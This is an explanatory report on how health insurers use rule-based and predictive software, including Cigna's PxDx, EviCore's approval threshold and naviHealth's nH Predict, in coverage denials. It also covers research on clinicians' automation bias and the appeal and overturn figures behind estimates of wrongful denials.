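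### Cigna's reply

Cigna (2023) said it applies PxDx to about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that it covers only for specific diagnoses, including chemical peels, dermabrasion and vitamin D tests. The review happens after treatment, so it cannot stop a patient from getting care. In its fuller account, Cigna said that 94% of the claims that go through PxDx are paid automatically, that the denials make up less than 1% of all its claims, and that a doctor can resubmit a denied claim with an updated diagnosis code.

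Cigna's and ProPublica's figures are closer than their language suggests. Cigna's *Customer Transparency Report* (2025) puts its medical claims for that year at about 155 million, so "less than 1%" could still mean nearly 1.55 million claims. ProPublica's count comes to about 1.8 million denials a year if those two months were typical.

PxDx doesn't block treatment, and ProPublica had quoted Cigna saying so, but a denial still leaves the doctor or the patient to bear the cost. Cigna says that doctors in its network should not bill patients for a service it has refused, in which case the doctor goes unpaid. Patients who saw a doctor outside the network don't have this protection.

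Cigna's claim that it built PxDx to speed up payment is less convincing, because it had already been paying for the nerve test without any review. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who had no part in developing PxDx, made the same point about the whole list, saying that Cigna used to pay these claims and then stopped.

Cigna also said that it "does not profit by denying claims – period", because the savings go to its clients. That is a fair description of self-funded plans, which cover about 79% of Cigna's medical members. The other 21% are in plans for which Cigna collects a premium and, by its own description, keeps what remains after paying for care and running costs as profit.

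The sharpest conflict is over whether doctors review PxDx denials. Muney said no doctor or nurse does, while Cigna says its medical directors review every claim where the codes don't match. The batches, the dashboards and the former doctors' accounts all support Muney, who was defending his own system and had no obvious reason to criticize it.

### A simple rule that patients could not see

Cigna is right that PxDx is not machine learning, because it is a fixed rule that an insurance clerk could apply with a printed list. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". But in ordinary usage, an algorithm is any set of steps that turns an input into a result, which includes matching codes against a list. In the same document, Cigna admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services are medically necessary.

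The dispute over the word matters because a law that covers only "AI" may, like the NAIC survey, miss PxDx, even though the system has probably produced more denials than many tools that do count as AI.

A patient who knew the rule could check it in a minute, but Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, didn't know it existed. In the fall of 2021, his doctor ordered a $350 blood test for his bone pain, and it confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay, in a letter from a medical director who denied about 60,000 claims in a single month. Van Terheyden suspected that she had not taken much care, but he couldn't find out.

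He appealed on medical grounds because the denial letter had given a medical reason. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the patient's records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, even though the test is meant to find one. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer ruled that it had been necessary, and Cigna paid.

Cigna says that it accepts more than 200 diagnosis codes for vitamin D tests, and that its letters to doctors explain how to resubmit a claim. If so, van Terheyden's doctor might have reversed the denial by sending a different code. If Cigna had written to van Terheyden that the code on the bill was not on its list, he would have known what to ask for and would not have had to argue about the condition of his bones.

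Part of the rule was public, since Cigna says it takes the accepted diagnoses from coverage policies on its website. But patients had no sign that software had applied those policies to their bill or that a doctor had approved the result in bulk, so of the three sources of opacity, this is mainly non-disclosure. In their *Third Amended Class Action Complaint*, Kisting-Leung, Dababneh and colleagues (2024) allege that Cigna left PxDx out of its policies and denial notices, and that the policies promised a decision "by a Medical Director". Cigna disputes how they describe these documents.

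Other insurers appear to use similar systems, although there is less evidence for this. It consists of Muney's account of his work at UnitedHealthcare and industry sources who told ProPublica that other large companies had such systems. UnitedHealthcare did not directly address the question. Cigna says that PxDx is largely based on Medicare's automated checks. According to ProPublica, those checks stop payment for wrongly coded claims and do not reject claims on medical grounds. Cigna replies that Medicare also refuses a claim without an accepted diagnosis code, and gives the doctor no chance to discuss the refusal with another doctor.

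Insurers can also use the information on a bill to reduce a payment instead of denying the claim. The American Medical Association (2025) objected to a Cigna policy planned for October 2025. Under the policy, Cigna could pay for some longer or more complex office visits at the next lower rate if the details on the claim did not support the higher one. Patients might never notice such a cut, because the dispute is between the insurer and the doctor.

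### EviCore's adjustable threshold

Software can also increase denials without flagging anyone for refusal. EviCore, which Cigna took over in 2018, reviews prior authorization requests for more than 100 insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people. In 2024, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that an algorithm handles these requests first and can approve them but not deny them.

Like the tool from the vendor Cohere, EviCore's algorithm scores each request by its chance of approval, and the company immediately approves those that pass a set threshold. Nurses and doctors check the rest against the company's guidelines, and only a doctor can issue the final denial. Five former employees said EviCore could adjust the algorithm, which some insiders called "the dial", to send more requests to these reviewers.

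In an invented example with 1,000 requests, the scores are accurate, so reviewers would turn down 10% of requests with a score of 90%, 20% of those with a score of 80%, and so on.

| Score | Requests | Denials with the threshold at 75% | Denials with the threshold at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 300 | 0 | 30 |
| 80% | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 60% | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 40 | 90 |

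With the threshold at 75%, people review 100 requests and deny 40. With it at 95%, they review 500 and deny 90. Whoever raised the threshold has more than doubled the number of patients refused, even though the guidelines are the same, the reviewers are no stricter, and a doctor has signed every denial. Choosing which cases a person reviews can matter as much here as it does with nH Predict's review dates.

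The extra 50 denials may be correct. They are requests that EviCore's reviewers would refuse under its guidelines if they saw them, but the insurer pays for them when the threshold is lower. A higher threshold catches more unnecessary care if the guidelines are sound, but it also delays 350 requests that reviewers go on to approve. If the guidelines are poor, a higher threshold exposes more patients to their errors. A federal audit in 2018 found that EviCore had contributed to "inappropriate denials" for 30 patients because it had not kept its cancer guidelines up to date.

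Some of EviCore's contracts give it a financial incentive to deny care. Under these contracts, it takes on the cost of a type of care and keeps part or all of what it doesn't spend. It has told insurers to expect savings of three dollars for every dollar they pay it. Former employees said that when EviCore wasn't saving a client enough to justify its contract, it adjusted its algorithm to send more requests for review, sometimes without the client's knowledge. When doctors or employers complained, it sent fewer. Two patients with the same heart condition and the same score could have their requests handled differently because their insurers had different arrangements with EviCore.

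Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, told reporters that changing the amount of manual review did not seem to break any standard. He was more troubled by contracts that reward the reviewer for cutting payments.

Cigna, responding for EviCore, said EviCore uses algorithms in some clinical programs "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and to reduce paperwork. It said the staff who develop the algorithms and deal with clients work separately from the reviewers, and that the most common reason for a denial is that the doctor left out necessary information. Cigna's statements and the former employees' claims could both be true. When the threshold rises, an algorithm that only speeds up approvals will speed up fewer of them, and the number of denials can change even if reviewers don't know where the threshold is set.

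No outsider has published a comparison of denials before and after EviCore moved the threshold, and the available figures are suggestive at best. In Arkansas, which makes companies publish their denial rates, EviCore has turned down almost 20% of requests in full or in part since 2021, compared with about 7% in Medicare Advantage in 2022. But EviCore specialises in expensive procedures, which insurers may well refuse more often. In Vermont's Medicaid program, its denial rate for heart imaging varied by quarter from 6.1% to almost 15%. Changes to the threshold could explain this variation, but so could changes in what doctors requested. The state said it did not believe EviCore's recommendations were unfair.

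Denial rates also don't include the requests that doctors stop making. Vermont's requests for cardiology scans fell by 38% in a little over a year. An EviCore executive called this the "sentinel effect", meaning that doctors order inappropriate care less often when they know someone is checking. Doctors told the reporters that some give up on legitimate requests because the process is so tiring.

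The best-known patient in the EviCore reporting is John Cupp, a 61-year-old Ohio welder with heart trouble. EviCore twice refused to approve a test in which doctors thread a catheter to the heart to look for blocked arteries. It later approved a cheaper stress test, and he died of cardiac arrest the day after that test, in March 2022. ProPublica consulted four heart specialists. Three thought the catheter test was appropriate, and the fourth would have started with the stress test. Cupp's case gives reason to question the guidelines, but there is no evidence that the dial affected it.

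### What insurers' newer AI tools do

Language models could change this work more than code matching did, because they can read a patient's notes. Insurers announced many AI products in 2025 and 2026, but they rarely say what kind of model a product runs on, and most of the uses they describe are clerical.

Aetna introduced a second version of its Claims Assist Manager in May 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Insurers Move AI Upstream Into the Care Decision*, Aetna's parent company, CVS Health, calls the tool "AI-powered" and says it cuts processing time by more than 20% for complex claims that need manual review. By that description, the tool helps the people who settle claims, but it is unclear whether it summarises records, suggests a decision or does something else, and whether the faster reviews end in more denials. Aetna told ProPublica in 2024 that it never automates denials on grounds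 of medical necessity.

Cigna has a virtual assistant that explains coverage and claims to members in conversational language, but the company still uses older methods for its quickest decisions. In 2025, it approved about 53% of electronically submitted prior authorizations within minutes, using what its transparency report calls "system-based rules and business logic".

The government is also testing AI for prior authorization in traditional Medicare, in a trial known as WISeR. Doctors and patients interviewed for *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) described the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape. The names of the companies involved have come out slowly. *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI* (Madley and Wolf, 2026), written for an advocacy group critical of insurers, cites records released under a freedom of information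 request that show Palantir, a data analytics company, belongs to the four-company consortium behind the trial's Arizona contractor.

None of these accounts documents a language model refusing a claim, but reviewers may also use AI tools that their companies have not approved. *Most health plans use AI but few have policies to govern it* (Rosanes, 2026) describes an index that found employees using such "shadow" tools at 60% of health insurers. The figure is not specific to claims review. But if a reviewer pastes a patient's notes into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the insurer may have no record that AI was involved in the decision.

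## What the reviewing doctor, the treating doctor and the patient can see

The medical director who signs a denial, the doctor who ordered the care and the patient who gets the letter each see a different part of the case. Any of them might want to know what a model predicted, what information it used, how often it is wrong and which coverage criterion the insurer applied. All three can usually find out the criterion, although the patient may have to appeal first. None of them can look up nH Predict's error rate, because naviHealth could not point reporters to any peer-reviewed study of the model's accuracy.

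### The medical director

UnitedHealth Group says the information from nH Predict goes to nursing facilities, care coordinators, patients, and patients' families and caregivers. The company does not list medical directors, although one cited the forecast in Frances Walter's case.

Other insurers have made a more general promise. In an industry survey described in Undark's *Will AI Fix Prior Authorization — or Make It Worse?*, every insurer that responded said it does not use AI to deny requests on medical grounds without a clinician's review. The promise does not cover what the clinician looks at. In *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) worry that software that gathers and summarises the evidence may suggest the "right" answer before the doctor has read anything else. They also report concerns that insurers press reviewers to follow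 the software's recommendations.

People often accept a machine's suggestion even when other information in front of them contradicts it. Researchers call this automation bias. They first described it in aviation and later found it among doctors using decision-support software.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of how much wrong AI suggestions mislead doctors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. The drop was smaller for very experienced radiologists, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

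Training doctors to evaluate AI output critically does not seem to remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course that included such training. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with the option of consulting ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the participants chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

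Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was probably larger than the overall gap. If both groups did equally well on the other three, it was about 28 points. But the comparison group had good advice, so the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the lost benefit of good advice. The trial therefore cannot show how much worse the physicians did than they would have done without AI.

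### Whether an explanation protects the reviewer

Evidence is mixed on whether doctors who can see the reasons for a suggestion will reject the bad ones. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations of the advice did not eliminate the effect.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports a similar result for written reasoning. Physicians who had seen a biased answer from a language model did no better after they also read the model's reasoning. But the estimates are extremely imprecise, so the study gives little information about the size of the effect.

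Explanations can also make wrong advice more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions, first alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether those sources supported the answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

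The important cases for a safety check are the 48 in which the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign persuasive sources at random, so the questions with such sources may have been harder. Still, a coverage reviewer who reads a recommendation to deny, with a Medicare rule cited beneath it, is in much the same position as the physicians who saw a source that seemed to support the AI.

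The most encouraging result comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), which randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work through 20 cases without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from a language model. Those who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, gave no clear benefit.

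Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the model's mistakes, but their figures give that little support. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists accepted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 30.6% with the plain answer and 80% with the ranked list. The model was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, against 75% for the plain answer), which may account for some of the gain. One analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the step-by-step version. Another, limited to cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, found no significant benefit.

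Showing similar past cases may work better than justifying an algorithm's answer. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found that explanations by example had the most consistently positive results. In one of the studies it covered, similar cases improved accuracy without making participants complacent, but there were only 16 participants. NaviHealth could show similar cases fairly easily, since nH Predict already works by comparing patients.

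### From diagnosis to coverage

The percentages above can't be used to estimate how many denials automation bias causes, because none of these doctors was deciding whether an insurer should pay. Researchers can count mistakes in an experiment because each diagnosis has a known right answer. A coverage decision depends on whether a patient meets a written criterion, and two careful doctors may disagree about that.

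Automation bias may well be stronger in coverage review. *MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, names time pressure as a main cause of the bias and says mental overload increases reliance on AI. The physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, while Cigna's dashboards allowed four minutes for a prior authorization request. People also defer more when a suggestion is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education. A radiologist can recheck the mammogram, but nobody can check on day 3 whether a prediction of 17 days of care is right.

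The participants in these experiments also had no employer that stood to gain or lose from their answers. If a naviHealth coordinator's managers judge her partly on how closely patients' stays match the forecast, she has a reason to follow it even if she does not believe it. She would then be obeying her managers rather than showing automation bias, and better training or clearer explanations would not solve the problem.

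When software is allowed only to approve requests and refers the rest to a reviewer, the reviewer can take a referral as a suggestion to deny, even if he never sees a score. Automation bias, the tendency to defer to software, would then push him towards wrongful denials, because he never sees the requests that the software wrongly approves.

The effect could also be weaker among medical directors than among the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment. Medical directors apply the same criteria every day and may learn from appeals where a tool goes wrong, while the experiment was designed to win the radiologists' trust before misleading them. Automation bias also requires a doctor who is at least weighing the case, so it does not explain PxDx, where doctors signed denials in an average of 1.2 seconds each.

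Direct evidence from insurers would settle more than another diagnostic trial would. Mello and her colleagues, quoted in Becker's Payer Issues' *‘Risks of supercharged flaws’ persist in AI-driven prior authorization, Stanford researchers say*, say that no study has compared denials, or wrongful denials, in reviews with and without AI, and that insurers have not shared how long human reviewers spend on the files they deny.

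### The treating doctor

Those treating the patient supply much of the information the insurer uses. naviHealth's *Clinical Documentation Submission Requirements* (2020) warns nursing facilities that a request without the required records may be delayed or denied. The facility knows what it sent, but it has no routine way to check which answers the care coordinator chose from the drop-down menus. If the coordinator wrongly entered that a patient can get to the toilet alone, the patient's doctor could correct the mistake at once, but only if the doctor knew about it.

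Doctors often don't know that a model was involved. Mello and colleagues report that less than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI. Some insurers provide general information. Highmark, for example, tells providers in its *Post Acute Care Management Program Admin Guide* that naviHealth uses "decision-support technology". That would not help a doctor dispute an individual patient's forecast.

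The treating doctor's main chance to object in person is the peer-to-peer call, a conversation with a medical director about a denial the insurer has made or is about to make. The doctor describes the patient, adds anything the paperwork left out and argues that the care meets the criterion. The medical director may then change the decision. The call is less formal than an appeal and does not replace one.

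Suppose the insurer wants to end coverage on day 17 for the 80-year-old woman with the broken hip. Her doctor can say that she still needs two people to help her stand, or that her wound needs a nurse's attention every day. He can also cite the insurer's own rules. UnitedHealthcare's *Skilled Nursing Facility, Rehabilitation, Long-Term Acute Care Hospital, and Private Duty Nursing* (2026) states that skilled therapy may be necessary to improve a patient's condition, maintain it or slow its decline, so a patient who has stopped improving may still qualify.

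The treating doctor cannot dispute the forecast because he doesn't know how it was made. The patients in the comparison group may have had a spouse at home, or no wound. Half of them may have stayed longer than 17 days. Any of these facts would weaken the case for ending his patient's coverage, but he can only guess at them. If he raises the model anyway, the medical director can answer, perhaps truthfully, that he did not use it. The treating doctor still doesn't know why the review took place on day 17 rather than a week later.

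In a 2025 survey by the American Medical Association, 61% of physicians worried that AI would increase denials of care they consider necessary, according to Undark. The survey measured opinion, so it can't show that AI has increased denials. Doctors also have a financial interest, since a denial can leave them unpaid. The association wants insurers to give detailed clinical reasons for each denial and to be more open about their algorithms. Only the second demand would help identify the unknown comparison group.

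### The patient's two notices

A Medicare Advantage patient who is about to lose coverage in a nursing facility can receive two standard forms. Everyone should get the short one, while the detailed one goes only to patients who appeal. The system grew out of a lawsuit settlement, as CMS (2003) explained when it issued the rules, so it is older than naviHealth and its designers did not have predictive models in mind. (A patient whom the insurer refuses to admit to a facility in the first place gets a different letter.)

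The short form is CMS's *Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage*. Under CMS's *Notice Instructions for the Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage (NOMNC)*, the facility or the plan must deliver it at least two calendar days before coverage ends, which can be less than 48 hours. The notice gives the date coverage will end, warns that the patient may have to pay for care after that date, and explains how to appeal. It has no required field for the reason coverage is ending, only an optional space for additional information. The patient signs the notice to confirm that she received and understood it.

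Once a patient appeals, the plan must send CMS's *Detailed Explanation of Non-coverage* by the close of business on the day the independent reviewer tells it about the appeal. The form must give the facts, Medicare rules and any plan policy behind the decision. CMS estimates that it takes 75 minutes to complete, compared with ten for the short notice.

If the woman with the broken hip gets the short notice at 4 p.m. on Monday and her coverage ends on Wednesday, she has until noon on Tuesday to appeal on time. That gives her 20 hours to contest a decision whose reasons she has not seen. Since January 2025, late appeals also go to the independent reviewer instead of back to the plan, according to *New Year New NOMNC and DENC Forms* by LeadingAge, an association of nonprofit providers of care for older people.

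If she appeals in time, the plan has to prove that ending coverage is correct, according to the federal regulation as published by FindLaw. She can also ask for a copy of what the plan sent to the reviewer. But the plan has until the end of the day after she asks to provide it, and the reviewer normally has to decide within a day of receiving the plan's information. If the detailed notice arrives on Tuesday evening and she asks for the copy on Wednesday morning, she may get the decision on Wednesday and the copy on Thursday.

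The table shows how a plan might fill in the detailed notice for her. The entries are invented, but they follow CMS's *Form Instructions for the Detailed Explanation of Non-Coverage (DENC)*, which call for the patient's current functioning and progress and the guidelines she does not meet.

| Field on the form | Invented entry | What she cannot learn about a model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts used | "You can walk 80 feet with a walker and dress with some help." | What the coordinator entered about her, and whether it was correct |
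| Detailed explanation and Medicare rules | "You no longer need skilled therapy every day, as Medicare's rules require." | How long the model expected her to stay, and whether that set the date of the review |
| Plan policy | "We relied only on Medicare's guidelines." | Whether staff used a model at all, and how often its forecasts are wrong |

The notice could omit any mention of the model even if every entry were true. The regulation requires the plan to disclose any "rationale" on which it based the decision, which would arguably include a forecast that a medical director relied on. But if UnitedHealth's directors do not rely on nH Predict, as the company says, the plan does not have to include the forecast in the notice or in the file it sends to the reviewer.

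If a patient has already won an appeal during the same period of care, the plan must now state on the form what specific change in her condition justifies ending coverage. LeadingAge's members reported patients who had to appeal as many as nine times, because plans issued new notices within a day or two of losing an appeal. The rule doesn't mention models, but it limits their influence, because a plan can hardly cite a forecast made at admission as a change in the patient's condition.

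### Whether the coverage criterion is explanation enough

Insurers can reply that patients do not need to know about the model because the legal basis for a denial is the coverage criterion, which is public, and a prediction does not change whether a patient needs daily skilled care. UnitedHealth Group made a similar argument in court when it opposed handing over material on the design of nH Predict as irrelevant to the patients' contract claims.

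This argument has a lot of merit. The form doesn't include a medical director's hunches either, and a denial that correctly applies the criterion is correct whatever prompted it. Patients can also win without knowing anything about the model, as Dolores Millam did. With PxDx, the criterion and the tool are almost the same thing, so disclosing the criterion largely discloses the tool.

Frances Walter's case is harder to reconcile with it, because the medical director treated the forecast as evidence that she no longer met the criterion. Disclosing only the criterion would have left out that evidence.

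The argument is also incomplete because a model can affect the outcome without being used in the decision itself. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare*, a commentary on the government's WISeR trial, warns that software that chooses which requests get extra scrutiny can become "the default gatekeeper" even when a clinician makes every final decision. The adjustable threshold that former EviCore employees described could send one patient's request to review but not another's that was equally strong. A refusal letter would cite the same published guideline wherever the threshold was set.

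Because reviewers can make mistakes, each extra review is another chance for a patient to lose coverage wrongly. Suppose a patient needs three more weeks of care and each review carries a 5% risk of wrongly ending her coverage. With four reviews instead of one, her risk rises to about 18.5%, assuming the mistakes are independent. A model that helps set the review dates can therefore more than triple her risk, even if every reviewer applies the public criterion in the same way, and she couldn't discover this by reading the criterion. An insurer might argue that a patient who was refused has lost nothing she was owed, much as a speeding driver can't complain that the police failed to stop someone else, but that argument holds only if reviewers make no mistakes. How much the extra reviews matter in practice depends on how often reviewers are wrong.

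## How often the denials are wrong

The best-known figure in the dispute over nH Predict, a "90% error rate", is an untested allegation from the complaint that Gene Lokken's estate and other patients filed against UnitedHealth in November 2023. The plaintiffs say that about 90% of appealed denials are reversed, and they treat that share as the model's error rate. They also say that only about 0.2% of patients appeal.

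### From appeals to all denials

The plaintiffs' two figures, that 0.2% of patients appeal and that 90% of appeals succeed, are compatible with any error rate from 0.18% to 99.98%, though neither extreme is believable. At those rates, if an insurer issues 100,000 denials, patients appeal 200 and get 180 overturned. Nobody reviews the other 99,800 again. If all of those were correct, only the 180 overturned denials were wrong, or 0.18% of the total. If none of them were correct, 99,980 denials were wrong, or 99.98%.

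If patients appeal a share *a* of denials and win a share *r* of those appeals, the share of all denials that are wrong is between *a* × *r* and 1 − *a* × (1 − *r*). The width of this range is 1 − *a*, the share of denials that nobody appealed, so a higher overturn rate moves the range up without narrowing it.

Even this range is accurate only if every appeal was decided correctly. A denial upheld on appeal can still be wrong. Dolores Millam, for example, lost two appeals before a judge told her insurer to pay.

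"Error rate" is also a misleading name for the figure. nH Predict forecasts how many days of care a patient will need, so its error would be the difference between that forecast and the number of days the patient turned out to need. A denial is a separate decision about whether the patient meets Medicare's criteria. Counting every reversed denial as the model's error assumes that the model caused them all, which the plaintiffs have yet to prove.

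### Who appeals, and why insurers give way

Denials that nobody appealed may be wrong more or less often than the others. Appealing takes effort, and patients and doctors are more likely to do it when they expect to win, which would make unappealed denials right more often. But some people with strong cases never appeal because they are confused, exhausted or alone. The insurer also seems to affect how often people appeal. In 2024, patients and doctors appealed 1.6% of denials at Kaiser, which generally runs its own hospitals, and 19.9% at CVS, according to KFF.

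A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first reviewer made a mistake, either. KFF notes that the original request may have lacked the documents needed to justify the care. If the doctor sends them with the appeal, the insurer approves care that the patient needed all along.

Insurers can contribute to that fault. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a staff report on the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers, describes emails in which UnitedHealthcare employees discussed "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" in post-acute care. They hoped to collect better clinical information when a request first came in. Yet in April 2022, naviHealth had told staff who took requests by phone not to "guide providers or give providers answers to the questions". The company may have wanted to stop doctors' offices from tailoring their answers,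 but the instruction could also leave requests incomplete.

The same employees asked whether machine learning could flag the cases most likely to end in an appeal. An insurer that corrected only those cases would lower its overturn rate without helping patients who never appeal. A falling overturn rate is therefore weak evidence that decisions have improved.

An insurer might also reverse a sound denial to protect its star rating. A Humana training presentation in the Senate report includes the line "Our star rating is affected by the rate we are overturned by Maximus," the company that hears second-level appeals. The slide shows that Humana knew about the effect, but not that it reversed sound denials because of it.

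### What the national figures allow

Medicare Advantage insurers report their prior authorization decisions to CMS. In 2024, the newest year KFF has analysed, patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the 4.1 million denials (about 470,000). Insurers reversed 80.7% of those (about 380,000), at least in part. Even if insurers decided every appeal correctly, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9% to 98%, because 88.5% were never appealed.

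The federal inspector general has since published figures for post-acute care in two June 2026 reports. The figures cover one month, June 2024, and 19 companies with about 86% of all Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% of Appealed SNF* (2026). The table applies the formula above to the appeal and overturn rates that KFF gives for each kind of facility.

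| Denials | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Lowest possible share wrong | Highest possible share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lokken complaint | 0.2% | 90% | 0.18% | 99.98% |
| All Medicare Advantage requests, 2024 | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% | 98% |
| Skilled nursing facility admissions, June 2024 | 18% | 95% | 17% | 99% |
| Rehabilitation hospital admissions, June 2024 | 31% | 43% | 13% | 82% |
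| Long-term acute care hospital admissions, June 2024 | 36% | 36% | 13% | 77% |

The figures for nursing facility denials come closest to the plaintiffs' claim. Insurers later reversed at least one in six of these denials. When patients appealed naviHealth's denials, insurers reversed 97% of them, a rate no lower than the rate for the others, according to HHS OIG. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed nursing facility denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. HHS OIG concluded that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed, and was also concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

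Chris Bond, a spokesperson for the insurers' association AHIP, said the reports ignored well-documented concerns about wide variation in the cost and quality of post-acute care, according to Patrick Connole. Such variation is a reason to review requests for this care, but it does not explain why insurers reversed almost every nursing facility denial that patients contested.

Denial rates can also mislead. If an insurer stops requiring authorization for routine care, its denial rate can rise without it refusing any more patients. In KFF's data for 2024, UnitedHealth denied 12.8% of requests, Humana 5.8% and Elevance 4.2%. But UnitedHealth received only 1.0 request per member, compared with 2.2 at Humana and 3.0 at Elevance, so all three issued about 13 denials per 100 members. Centene received 2.9 requests per member and denied 12.3% of them, or about 36 per 100 members.

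### Reopening a sample of denials

A better estimate requires re-examining denials whether or not the patient appealed. The inspector general did this with a sample of requests that Medicare Advantage insurers denied in 2019. The resulting 2022 report, summarised by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that 13% of the denied prior authorization requests met Medicare's coverage rules, or a projected 84,812 requests for 2019. Transfers to post-acute facilities were among the most common of these. Insurers said that cheaper care, such as home health visits, would be enough, but it would not have met the patients' needs.

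The 13% also gives a rough idea of how unusual appealed cases are. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage denials and won more than eight in ten of those appeals, according to KFF, so successful appeals made up about 6% of all denials. If 13% of all denials were wrong, the other seven percentage points came from the 92.5% that nobody appealed, and about 8% of those were wrong. The two figures come from different samples, and the inspector general's reviewers may not have applied the same test as insurers do on appeal. But the gap between 8% and 80% is so large that applying the overturn rate to all denials probably overstates the number of errors several times over.

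Such reviews depend on the reviewer's judgment. In a June 2020 training exercise, seven Humana reviewers considered the same request for a long-term acute care hospital. Four voted to deny it and three to approve it. A month earlier, on a different case, six of the seven had agreed on a denial. A study that used only one reviewer per file would count some honest disagreements as errors.

CMS also audits insurers, but its audits check whether they follow the rules and don't estimate the share of denials that are wrong. In 2015, the agency cited insurers for clinically inappropriate denials under 56% of the contracts it audited. More recently, Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* reported CVS's statement that it had received a perfect score in an audit of its compliance with CMS's 2024 rules, and Humana's that an audit of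 its prior authorization decisions had produced no findings on post-acute care. These results count in the companies' favour, but the Senate staff warned that the criteria for post-acute care are so flexible that a wrongful denial can go unnoticed unless someone inspects the case closely, and that CMS had not explained how often its physicians would do so.

Medicare Advantage members use less post-acute care than people in traditional Medicare, and some studies, including one of patients with hip fractures, found that their outcomes were as good or better. That suggests some of the care insurers avoid paying for is unnecessary. But most of these comparisons use data from 2018 or earlier, before the sharpest rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials.

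### The Senate investigation

The Senate report, which Senator Richard Blumenthal's majority staff published in October 2024, draws on more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS. The three companies also supplied figures, which regulators did not require, on how often they had denied requests to admit patients to each type of post-acute facility.

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. Its rate for all services barely changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022, so the increase was not visible in the public totals. The table compares the companies, with combined rates for Humana and CVS calculated from the counts in the report's appendix.

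| Insurer | All post-acute requests denied, 2019 | 2022 | Nursing facility requests denied, 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealthcare | 8.7% | 22.7% | 1.4% | 12.6% |
| Humana | 20.7% | 24.6% | 7.1% | 6.3% |
| CVS | 24.1% | 25.9% | 18.8% | 19.7% |

UnitedHealthcare's denial rate surged to 22.7%, close to the rates its two main competitors already had. That makes it harder to attribute the rate to one company's algorithm. UnitedHealthcare's new denials could still be wrong, since all three insurers could be refusing too much care.

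The most relevant UnitedHealthcare documents concern a different tool, the "HCE Auto Authorization Model", which sorted requests into those it could approve automatically and those a person had to review. According to minutes from April 2021, tests had produced "faster handle times" and "an increase in adverse determination rate". Clinicians still made the denials, but they denied more requests when they used the tool. The minutes attribute the extra denials to evidence that the original reviewers had missed. A committee tentatively approved the model the next month.

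CVS's documents show that it saved far more by denying care than it expected to save by speeding up approvals. In October 2022, it estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, while 225,000 denials had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. Both figures cover all its business, not only Medicare. CVS had also tested a model that predicted which inpatient requests it would approve. On Medicare Advantage requests, the model would have lost CVS more than $400,000 if set to maximise automatic approvals, but gained it about $3.6 million if set to maximise savings.

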